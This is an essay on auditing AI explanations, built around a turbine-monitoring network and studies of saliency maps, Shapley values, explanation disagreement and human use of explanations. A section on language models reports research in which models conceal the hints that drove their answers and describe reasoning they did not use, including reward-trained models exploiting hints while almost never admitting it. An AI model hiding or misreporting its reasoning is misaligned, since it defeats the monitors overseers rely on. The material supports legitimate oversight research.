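In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, Chesterman (2020) accepts that medicine can judge a treatment by its results, but argues that legal decisions require an assessment of the individual case. In Wisconsin, a judge cited a COMPAS score when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, and neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had calculated the score. Even if the program was accurate on average, Loomis could not have known from that whether his own score contained a mistake. Chesterman adds that some grounds for a decision are unacceptable however well they predict. A judge may not give someone a longer sentence because of race, even if statistics seem to support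 it.

An auditor could make testing more specific by reporting what happened after every earlier stop with a score between 0.5 and 0.6, or by correcting a disputed input and running the system again, if the supplier allows it. These results would probably satisfy the turbine crew, but they would not satisfy a defendant, who is entitled to know why the court decided as it did and to argue with the reasons.

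### Conditions that the tests missed

An overall result can also hide how little testing a rare condition received. Suppose the network has passed 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Conditions | Clean trials | Failure rate is below about |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Usual bearing, normal speed | 2,700 | 0.11% |
| Usual bearing, high speed | 270 | 1.1% |
| New type of bearing | 30 | 10% |

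The network could still fail on almost one in ten of the new bearings. The usual response is to test subgroups separately. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026) recommends this, along with tests at outside institutions and on future patients.

Subgroup tests need a lot of data. If an auditor sets limits for 20 groups at 95% confidence each, there is a good chance that at least one limit is wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the auditor needs 99.75% confidence in each. That raises each limit from 3/n to 6/n, so every group needs twice as many trials to reach the same limit.

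Nobody can list every rare condition in advance, so supporters of testing also want continuous monitoring. The manufacturer might promise an average of no more than one false stop a year. If that were true, the chance of four or more in a year would be about 2%, so a fourth false stop within a year would be a good reason to suspend the network. But someone has to find out which stops were false. On the night of the first stop, the supervisor restarted the turbine without inspecting the bearing, so nobody can tell whether that stop was false.

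Monitoring also detects failures only after they happen. This is acceptable at the power station if the failure is a few hours of lost output, but not if a turbine destroys itself.

### Right for the wrong reason

A system can pass its tests by relying on something that will not hold in use. London discusses a pneumonia model that ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have taken away the care that made the prediction true. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct.

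London replies that the model accurately predicted death under existing care, but that nobody had validated it for deciding who needed care. A trial of that second task should have revealed the danger, but it might also have harmed patients. A doctor who read the model's weight for asthma could have spotted the mistake before anyone was at risk.

Tests on new data catch many wrong cues. The program that sorted posts about religion did so badly on ordinary web pages that this result alone was enough to reject it. However, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) points out that a model could stay accurate in a new setting while relying on different features. If the turbine's network responds to a quirk of one make of temperature sensor, it may pass at every power station that uses that make and fail when a station switches to another.

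Testers can remove the quirk from recordings of real failures and see whether the network still raises the alarm, without seeing its weights. But someone must first suspect the quirk, and that suspicion is likely to come from an engineer who knows the sensor or from an explanation of an earlier stop.

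## Do explanations produced afterwards report the real causes?

An explanation of an earlier stop can help engineers find a bad temperature sensor only if temperature affected the network's score. If a chart shows vibration as the cause, but the network would have given much the same score without it, the chart is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to someone who knows bearings.

"What really produced the output" can mean the inputs that made a difference, which anyone with a working copy of the network can test by changing them. It can also mean the steps by which the network turned the inputs into a score. To examine those steps, an auditor needs the weights and some way to interpret them. Most tests of faithfulness cover only the inputs.

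### How to test an explanation

The simplest test is deletion. An auditor replaces the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with normal values and checks whether the score falls further than when other inputs are replaced. When the turbine's score was 0.80, a normal vibration reading would have lowered it by 0.60 and a normal temperature by 0.40, so a chart that ranks vibration first passes the test. As with Shapley values, though, the altered case may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall only for that reason.

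*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) mentions a variant called Remove and Retrain, in which engineers retrain the model without the supposedly important inputs and measure how much worse it performs. Outsiders rarely have the access needed to do this. The method also tests a new network instead of the one that stopped the turbine, and the new network may have learned to manage without vibration data.

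Another option is to try the explanation method on a model whose workings people already know. The manufacturer could apply LIME to a short rule list and check that it picks out the readings in the rule that applied. A method that fails this test is unsafe to use on the network. It may still fail on the network after passing the test, and nobody can check its explanations there because the right answers for a real black box are unknown.

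### Scrambling the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

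Two of the methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained network.

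Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, a person could still make out the bird in the map after the researchers scrambled several blocks of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the one in the original map. People who judge a map by eye could therefore easily accept a worthless one. Standard quality measures may not help either, since *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the methods that failed had scored very well on them.

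*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the images used. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The results probably differ because, when an image contains one prominent object, an outline of that object is roughly the right answer, so the maps from a good network and a random one look alike. The reply weakens the verdict on particular methods, but the test is still worth running, preferably on the kind of data the system will handle.

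Some newer models produce the map as part of the decision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier of this type, whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. This shows that the maps depend on what the network learned, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it.

Explanations of tabular data can fail in the same way. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer data, where it reached 96% accuracy, and another on the same data with random labels. The SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart. The turbine manufacturer could run the same check by training a second network on readings with shuffled failure labels. If its charts look like those of the real network, the charts are weak evidence of what the real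 network learned about failing bearings.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees minded if the methods named different inputs as most important, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered the score. Differences in the numbers themselves didn't bother them, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales.

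The researchers turned these complaints into measurements. The most lenient one is the overlap between two lists of the k most important inputs:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

If one method lists vibration, temperature and speed, and another lists vibration, load and oil pressure, their agreement is one third because they share one of three features. Stricter versions of this measure also require shared features to have the same rank or the same sign.

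Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 inputs | For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants |
| German credit records, 20 inputs | Generally more disagreement than on COMPAS |
| News sentences, with each word as an input | For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank |
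| Photographs divided into regions | LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the model's complexity, so it may be worst for the models that most need explaining.

Few practitioners had a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a follow-up survey, 14 people said they encountered such conflicts at work. Half of them used rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, and about a third had no solution. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

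Two methods can disagree and both be right if they answer different questions, as the turbine's Shapley shares and counterfactual did. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different methods give more similar explanations. That would spare the crew some confusion, but they would still need another test of whether the shared explanation was true, because methods can also agree and be wrong.

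### Why shares of the score can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that Shapley values can be no better than guessing for many practical questions about a model, even though they have a mathematical justification that most rival methods lack.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between this score and the average score on a set of reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate curve for each input, each input gets the share it would get from its own curve alone.

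The trouble comes from completeness, which makes a reading's share depend also on the reference cases, and these may be far from that reading. An engineer usually wants to know what would happen if the reading were slightly different. Suppose, for simplicity, that three networks take only vibration as input, and that all three gave a score of 0.53 at 6.8 mm/s on the night of the stop.

| Network | Score at 6.3 mm/s | Score at 7.3 mm/s | Average score on reference readings | Vibration's share |
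|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A and B have the same share, but slightly less vibration would have kept the turbine running with A and not with B. A and C behave identically near 6.8 mm/s but have different shares. A flexible network's curve can take many shapes between the present reading and the reference readings, so almost any share is compatible with almost any behaviour near the present reading.

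To state the result exactly, imagine a user who sees only the shares and must say whether raising a reading would raise or lower the score. Specificity is the probability of a right answer when the score would rise, and sensitivity is the probability of a right answer when it would fall, each taken for the least favourable network. For any complete and linear method:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

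Someone who tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each and so reaches the same limit. A similar result holds for whether the score depends on a reading at all, so a share of zero doesn't prove that the network ignored an input.

The theorem applies to most neural networks but not to linear models, because it assumes a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way. It also concerns the worst case, which ordinary training might rarely produce. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the networks' real behaviour with what the explanations implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients were sometimes much better on tabular data, probably because they use only nearby cases, but on images no method did noticeably better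 than chance.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial solution. It argues that assigning a share of the score to each input fails even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, but that assigning shares to groups of inputs can succeed. For the turbine, one could truthfully report that high vibration and high temperature together added 0.70 to the score, without splitting that figure between them.

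Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times to find out. Suppose an auditor wants to detect whether changes of up to 5% in a group of ten inputs can move the score by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the score can change, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the same calculation gives only 14 for the turbine's two readings. Testing a model this way therefore takes little computation if it has a few inputs, but a great deal if its input is a raw signal.

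### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own network all want the most revealing explanation, whereas a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't contest. People who deal with a human expert repeatedly can catch the expert giving false reasons, and the prospect of losing their trust keeps the expert honest, but an applicant who receives one explanation from a bank doesn't have this protection.

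Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has many defensible reasons for a decision and no unique true one, so the bank does not have to lie. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

Even the choice of model gives the bank some freedom over the explanations. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions but could produce quite different SHAP charts for the same patient. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. An inspector could hardly object to either model, since both work. Researchers have also shown that a developer can build a model that passes checks on its explanations but decides on grounds they don't show.

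Bordt and colleagues therefore advise ignoring the company's explanations and testing the decisions. An inspector with the source code and training data could rule out a faulty or rigged explanation program, but would still have no standard for deciding which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

This goes a little too far, because an inspector can check a counterfactual and an applicant can use it, even if others are also true. The paper also admits that an inspector's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and says that what matters is who designs and runs them. So the argument is strongest against explanations that the interested party selects. The turbine's supplier and manufacturer do business for years and both want fewer false stops, so their relationship is mostly cooperative, at least until one of them claims compensation.

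### Language models that state their own reasons

A language model can write its own explanation. Reasoning models produce a long text called a chain of thought before they answer, and it looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Companies and regulators hope to catch misbehaviour by reading this text, so it has become important to know whether it really is such a record.

The usual test relies on planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The score is:

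faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

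Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rate also depended a good deal on the type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
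|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to mention social pressure. An auditor may worry more about social pressure, because it is common in ordinary use.

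These rates are imprecise. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge, another language model, counted more responses as acknowledgements. Scoring his data with a different procedure gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. By contrast, Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in over 9,000 cases and found that they almost never mentioned hints unprompted but admitted to noticing them when asked. Instructing the models to report hints worked, but it also produced false reports.

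Which text the auditor sees also matters. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought from the models Young tested, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Many companies show customers only the answer and a summary of the reasoning, so customers may never see the full chain of thought, which is the most informative text.

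*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. Many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half for some models. When models were allowed to write more, they mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper also shows that a hint can change the answer by changing the written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. The reasoning then contributes to the answer, but an auditor reading it wouldn't learn that the hint caused the change.

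Researchers have since refined the test. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses open-ended questions so that a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by luck. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses no hints. One of its tests checks whether a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with different arguments. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

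The most encouraging recent result comes from *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), also from October, which tested eleven models with hints that gave an answer and hints that the model had to work out by arithmetic. The models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them, but concealed use of the arithmetic hints was about as rare as expected by chance. A model that needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer can't easily omit that reasoning from the text. Chains of thought may therefore be a fairly good guard against elaborate schemes but a poor one against simple biases, such as a preference for whatever the user seems to want.

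The turbine's network does not produce written explanations, but the manufacturer might be tempted to add a language model that turns each log entry into a paragraph for the crew. The language model would be describing another model's decisions, and its paragraphs could be no better than the log and charts they were based on.

### Following the computation inside

Hint tests change a model's input and examine its output, while tracing examines the steps in between. Researchers at Anthropic published an influential example of tracing in March 2025, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable stand-in made of "features", each of which responds to a recognisable idea, such as a number that ends in 9. They then mapped which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. To check the map, they suppressed or strengthened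 a feature inside the real model and saw whether the output changed as predicted.

Researchers examined how a model added 36 and 59. The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the total, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was right, but the model had not used the method it described. A hint test would not have exposed this, because nothing had misled the model. It had presumably learned to explain addition from texts written by people and to do addition in some other way during training.

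The researchers said that their tracing maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those maps showed only a fraction of the model's computation. A person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The readable stand-in also only approximates the real model, so the maps may not show the real causes either, though the experiments on the real model partly address this. For now, tracing seems more useful for investigating a few important decisions than for explaining each one as it happens.

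### What an auditor can verify

Given a working copy of the model, an auditor can check part of every kind of explanation.

| Explanation | How to check it | What the auditor must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Enter the altered readings and see whether the decision changes | That the provider hasn't left out other, less convenient counterfactuals |
| Feature attribution | Recalculate the shares with the same method and reference cases | That the shares answer the question the recipient is asking |
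| Surrogate, such as the rules of Müller and colleagues | Compare it with every recorded decision | That it holds for new cases, and that the model reasons in a similar way |
| A language model's stated reason | Remove the stated factor and ask again | That no unstated factor mattered |
| Traced computation | Suppress the traced part and see whether the output changes | That the untraced part is unimportant |

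With a readable model, as Rudin argues, the explanation is the computation itself, and an auditor can follow it by hand.

Confirming that something mattered is much easier than confirming that it did not. One run with a normal temperature can show that temperature affected the stop, but to show that a quirk of the sensor never affects the score, the auditor has to try many combinations of readings. A supplier's claim that its network "does not use" some input therefore deserves more suspicion than a claim about what it does use. If the supplier refuses to let anyone run the network, the crew has to trust the supplier even about what would have happened at a normal temperature.

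## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

Suppose the supplier does let the crew run the network, and they confirm that a normal temperature would have kept the turbine running. The shift operator still has to decide whether to restart it, and a true explanation may not help with that. It could make the operator more confident, or better at predicting the network's next score, without preventing any wrong restarts. Studies often measure one of these outcomes and treat it as a sign of the others. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, note that most evaluations of explanations with human participants have relied solely on the participants' own ratings.

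### A visible formula for apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured confidence, understanding and decisions separately. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices, most with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which in the New York version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment but made the same predictions either way, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented it.

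In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-part formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were also more confident in it than people who had the hidden eight-part model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not reproduce this difference. Their decisions were no better than those of the other participants. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than the others did, although people would on average have done better to copy it.

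The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added value for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, and that working out the model's answer in advance had fixed a high price in their minds. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment was unusual led people to correct the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

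These results are evidence against installing a readable model and relying on its users to notice its mistakes. They are weaker evidence against Rudin's case for readable models in an audit, because the researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms, so they invented an apartment with too many. An auditor has the same kind of task, and more time for it than an operator has at 02:14. The operator's situation is more like the participants', and a warning that the readings are unlike the training data might help the operator more than a full list of rules.

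### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested people doing their own jobs rather than non-experts paid a small fee to price apartments. At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, 48 employees inspected 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 were defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. The researchers randomly assigned 22 employees to see only the score and 26 to also see a heatmap that coloured the places where the board differed most from faultless ones. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Again, some saw only a score and the others also saw a heatmap.

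The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards accepted and the share of defective boards rejected.

| Result | Inspectors, score only | Inspectors, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
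| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps did not slow anyone down. The study is some of the best evidence that explanations improve decisions, because the participants were professionals and the groups differed only in the heatmap.

But most of the improvement came from inspectors overruling fewer correct predictions, not from catching more of the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. An average inspector without a heatmap overruled about 13 of its 195 correct predictions, and one with a heatmap overruled about three. That is ten fewer errors, compared with about half an error fewer on the five wrong predictions. Inspectors without a heatmap did worse than the AI would have done alone (95.6%).

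Nobody told the inspectors how accurate the AI was. If they had known it was right on 195 of 200 boards, those without a heatmap might have overruled it less often, and the heatmap's advantage might have been smaller. Supporters of behavioural testing could reasonably ask for a comparison of inspectors with and without heatmaps when both groups know the AI's accuracy.

The radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the AI's correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of its wrong ones. An auditor would hope for them to overrule more, though with only five wrong predictions in the set, the drop may be due to chance. Accepting a wrong prediction without proper checking is called overreliance, and Senoner and colleagues report that earlier studies disagree on whether explanations reduce it. They also cite a study of the diagnosis of hospital patients in which explanations raised accuracy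 by only 1.5 percentage points, but they think the study's deliberate inclusion of biased AI may have lowered participants' trust.

### An explanation, or only a pointer?

A heatmap on a circuit board shows the inspector both what lowered the AI's score and where to look. The Siemens experiment could not separate these effects, because no group received a location without an explanation. One clue is that laypeople who did the same task online gained almost as much from the heatmap as the inspectors did, 6.3 points of balanced accuracy against 7.7. The inspectors would probably have gained much more than the laypeople if they had been comparing the AI's reasoning with their knowledge of circuit boards.

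Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld came closer to isolating the effect of showing people where to look. Thirty people looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds, each with 81 bars. Before each picture, a message stated that "machine learning" had found the chocolate faulty or okay. In half of the trials with this support, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers had used no AI and had written the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves, so the boxes could not explain anything. Yet the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and the average response time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. Evidently, showing people where to look is enough to produce such gains.

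Explanations can also mislead people. In some trials, the verdict "faulty" was right, but the box marked an intact bar instead of the faulty one. People then tended to miss the fault. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the faulty bar less often, though individuals differed a great deal.

Research on visual cues had found the same pattern in more serious settings. In one study of mammograms, marks on healthy tissue led readers to pass images that showed cancer. In another, marks helped weaker readers but made stronger ones worse. Unbroken circles around suspected tumours helped people find tumours inside the circles more than broken circles did, but also made people more likely to miss tumours outside them. The most effective cues therefore seem to carry the greatest risk when they are wrong.

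If a chart shows temperature as the main cause of a stop, the turbine crew might check the cooling, find a blocked filter, and restart the machine without looking for a cracked ring. Even a faithful chart could lead to this, because it shows what moved the score, and the crack may have had little influence on the score.

### Two bad processes out of 200

Engineers with weeks to investigate can treat a pointer differently. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, worked with Hitachi ABB, which makes power semiconductors in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Its transistor chips go through 200 processes, and some fail the final electrical test. The company supplied records of 1,197 production batches, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements for each batch. The researchers trained a model to predict the yield, the share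 of chips that pass, and calculated the Shapley value of every measurement in every batch. They then scored each process k:

Θₖ = Σ over j in Pₖ of [ (1/M) · Σᵢ |φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾| ]

Pₖ is the set of measurements that belong to process k, M is the number of batches, and φⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the share of measurement j in the prediction for batch i. The formula ignores whether a share is positive or negative, so a process scores highly if its measurements often move the predicted yield in either direction.

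Two processes stood out, an implantation step with a score of 4.18 and an etching step with 2.30. The engineers could not adjust the measurements directly, but they could choose which machine performed each step, and one machine for each step had more favourable Shapley values. The company tested these machine choices on a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips. It split the wafers into four groups of six and treated them identically in every other process. The yields below are on a scale where 0 is the worst batch in the records and 100 is the best.

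| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 38.2 |
| Recommended | Poor | 50.6 |
| Poor | Recommended | 85.7 |
| Recommended | Recommended | 86.0 |

Production experts then suggested physical causes: the poorly performing implantation machines shed particles, and the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers. A standard linear method had missed the etching step.

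The company put the reduction in lost yield at 21.7%. That figure compares the six wafers in the best group with the average of past batches, so it is less reliable than the difference between the four groups. When the company later applied the method to another chip, losses fell by 51.3%, but that figure compares one period with the next, without a control group. The study also did not compare engineers who had explanations with engineers who had none. It shows that Shapley values led to a useful experiment, but other engineers might have thought of the same experiment without them.

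The results are consistent with the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that Shapley values can mislead. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel warn that their method relies on correlations and cannot establish causes. They used it to choose possible causes, then tested those on wafers. The ranking was a poor guide to the size of each effect in that batch, because the lower-ranked etching machine accounted for nearly all the gain. The researchers explain that the poor implantation machines had been used more often, which raised that step's score across the records. If the turbine's charts repeatedly pointed to one make of temperature sensor, the manufacturer could test this the same way, by swapping the sensor on a few machines.

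### What different groups ask for

Inspectors needed a location, and process engineers needed a list of possible causes. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider range of people about generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The 400 respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of transparency and reported which ones their tools offered.

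| Group | Average importance (0–100) | Average availability | Say current practice meets their needs very well | Set apart by the value they give to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 end-users | 82 | 47% | 28% | Sources for what the AI says |
| 94 builders of AI products | 84 | 65% | 53% | Limits on what the system is for |
| 56 policymakers | 83 | 60% | 49% | Training data, effects on society, independent audits |

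The groups largely agreed on what matters but differed more in what they thought they were getting. Only 29% of end-users, compared with 73% of builders, knew of system cards, which are documents in which developers describe a system and its risks. Needs also changed with the task. When end-users imagined asking a chatbot about their health, the share who ranked limits on use among their top three features rose from 12% to 44%.

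All three groups lacked an indication of how certain the AI was, and the gap was especially large for end-users. Such an indication would resemble the warning about unusual apartments, one of the few additions in these experiments that helped people correct a model's mistakes. But a survey can only record what people think would help them, and the apartment studies show that people can feel informed and still decide badly. The sample also had no separate group of auditors or plant operators, and a chatbot user's wish for sources has no obvious equivalent for someone using a bearing monitor.

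### Bad explanations or the wrong users?

The results may be disappointing because explanations don't work, or because engineers designed them for themselves and researchers then tested them on people with other needs. Smith and colleagues favour the idea that technical communities shape transparency tools to suit their own skills, and their survey gives it some support.

Laypeople gained nearly as much as trained inspectors from the Siemens heatmaps. Data scientists should be the best suited to tools such as LIME and SHAP, but they also misread them, so technical training evidently does not keep people from being misled by a persuasive chart. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which the charts often gave data scientists a false sense of security, so that they trusted the tools too much and misused them.

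A better predictor may be whether the recipient can check the explanation against something other than the model. An inspector can look at the marked spot and see that the component is missing. The chip engineers could run wafers through another machine. A radiologist shown a coloured patch on an X-ray can only look again at the same ambiguous shadow, and the gain there was smaller. The turbine crew can check a claim about a loose sensor in minutes, but they have to open the bearing to check a claim about a cracked ring. This is an inference from a handful of studies with very different tasks. Being able to check the explanation also wasn't enough in the chocolate experiment, where people checked the marked bar but then searched too little elsewhere.

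### Auditors as users

Unlike an inspector deciding whether to accept a board, or any of the other people above, an auditor has to judge whether the system works as its provider claims. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues at the consulting firm Protiviti, considers whether internal auditors can use LIME and SHAP for this, and answers that "it depends". The paper calls for explanations that are clear and reliable and that an auditor can act on. It rates SHAP as low in clarity compared with other techniques, and points out that programming is not an auditor's core skill.

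Damen and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which loans will go bad. For one applicant it gave an 82% probability of a bad loan, and LIME's chart showed a low checking account balance and a low age as the main reasons. The chart is useful because an auditor would probably want to pursue the applicant's age, but it does not reveal the model's most obvious weakness. In a test on 200 loans, 38 of the 59 that the model labelled bad were good. Damen and colleagues therefore advise auditors to assess explanations together with the model's accuracy and stability. They argue from practice and do not test whether auditors with charts find more problems, and none of the experiments above had auditors as participants.

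### Planting faults to test an audit

The obvious experiment is to give auditors systems with known faults and count how many of the faults they find. Auditors' findings can be checked against the planted faults, but a real decision may have no definite right answer. Müller and Knoll point out in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* that many real decisions depend on subjective criteria, such as whether an imperfect item of food still looks edible.

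For the turbine, the organisers could prepare case files with logs, scores and charts. Some cases would involve a loose sensor, an unapproved threshold change, or a network trained to respond to a quirk of one make of sensor. The chocolate experiment is a good model for the rest of the design because it varied the verdict and the pointer separately.

| Case file | What the explanation does | What the result would show |
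|---|---|---|
| False stop caused by a loose vibration sensor | Names vibration | Whether a good pointer speeds up the search |
| The same false stop | Names temperature | Whether a bad pointer ends the search too early |
| False stop caused by a quirk of the sensor | Gives a plausible reason for stopping | Whether the auditor accepts a good story |
| Failing bearing, low score | Gives no cause for concern | Whether silence reassures the auditor |
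| Sound bearing, low score, no fault | Gives no cause for concern | How often auditors report faults that don't exist |

The main result would be the share of planted faults that auditors found and traced to the right cause. The organisers would also need to record the time taken and the number of false findings, since an auditor who objects to everything would find every fault. A separate questionnaire could measure satisfaction.

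One group of auditors would get only the log, a second the log with real charts, and a third the log with charts from a network whose weights the organisers had scrambled. If the scrambled charts helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would have come from having any chart to react to. A fourth group could get a working copy of the network and no charts, which would test Bordt and colleagues' advice to examine decisions directly.

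If auditors found 50% of the faults with only the log and 70% with charts added, such a trial would need only about 90 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Judgments by the same auditor, or about the same fault, are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Most of the files should be free of faults, because people who expect a fault in every file may search harder than they would in an ordinary audit. In the Siemens experiment, 14% of the boards were defective, more than the inspectors would normally see.

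## How much must be disclosed, and to whom?

A trial with planted faults works only if the organisers can hand out logs, charts and a working copy of the network. Outside an experiment, the owner of these materials may refuse to share them. For the turbine, the purchase contract mostly determines who gets access to them. A loan applicant rejected by an algorithm usually has no such contract, so the law has to specify what the lender must disclose.

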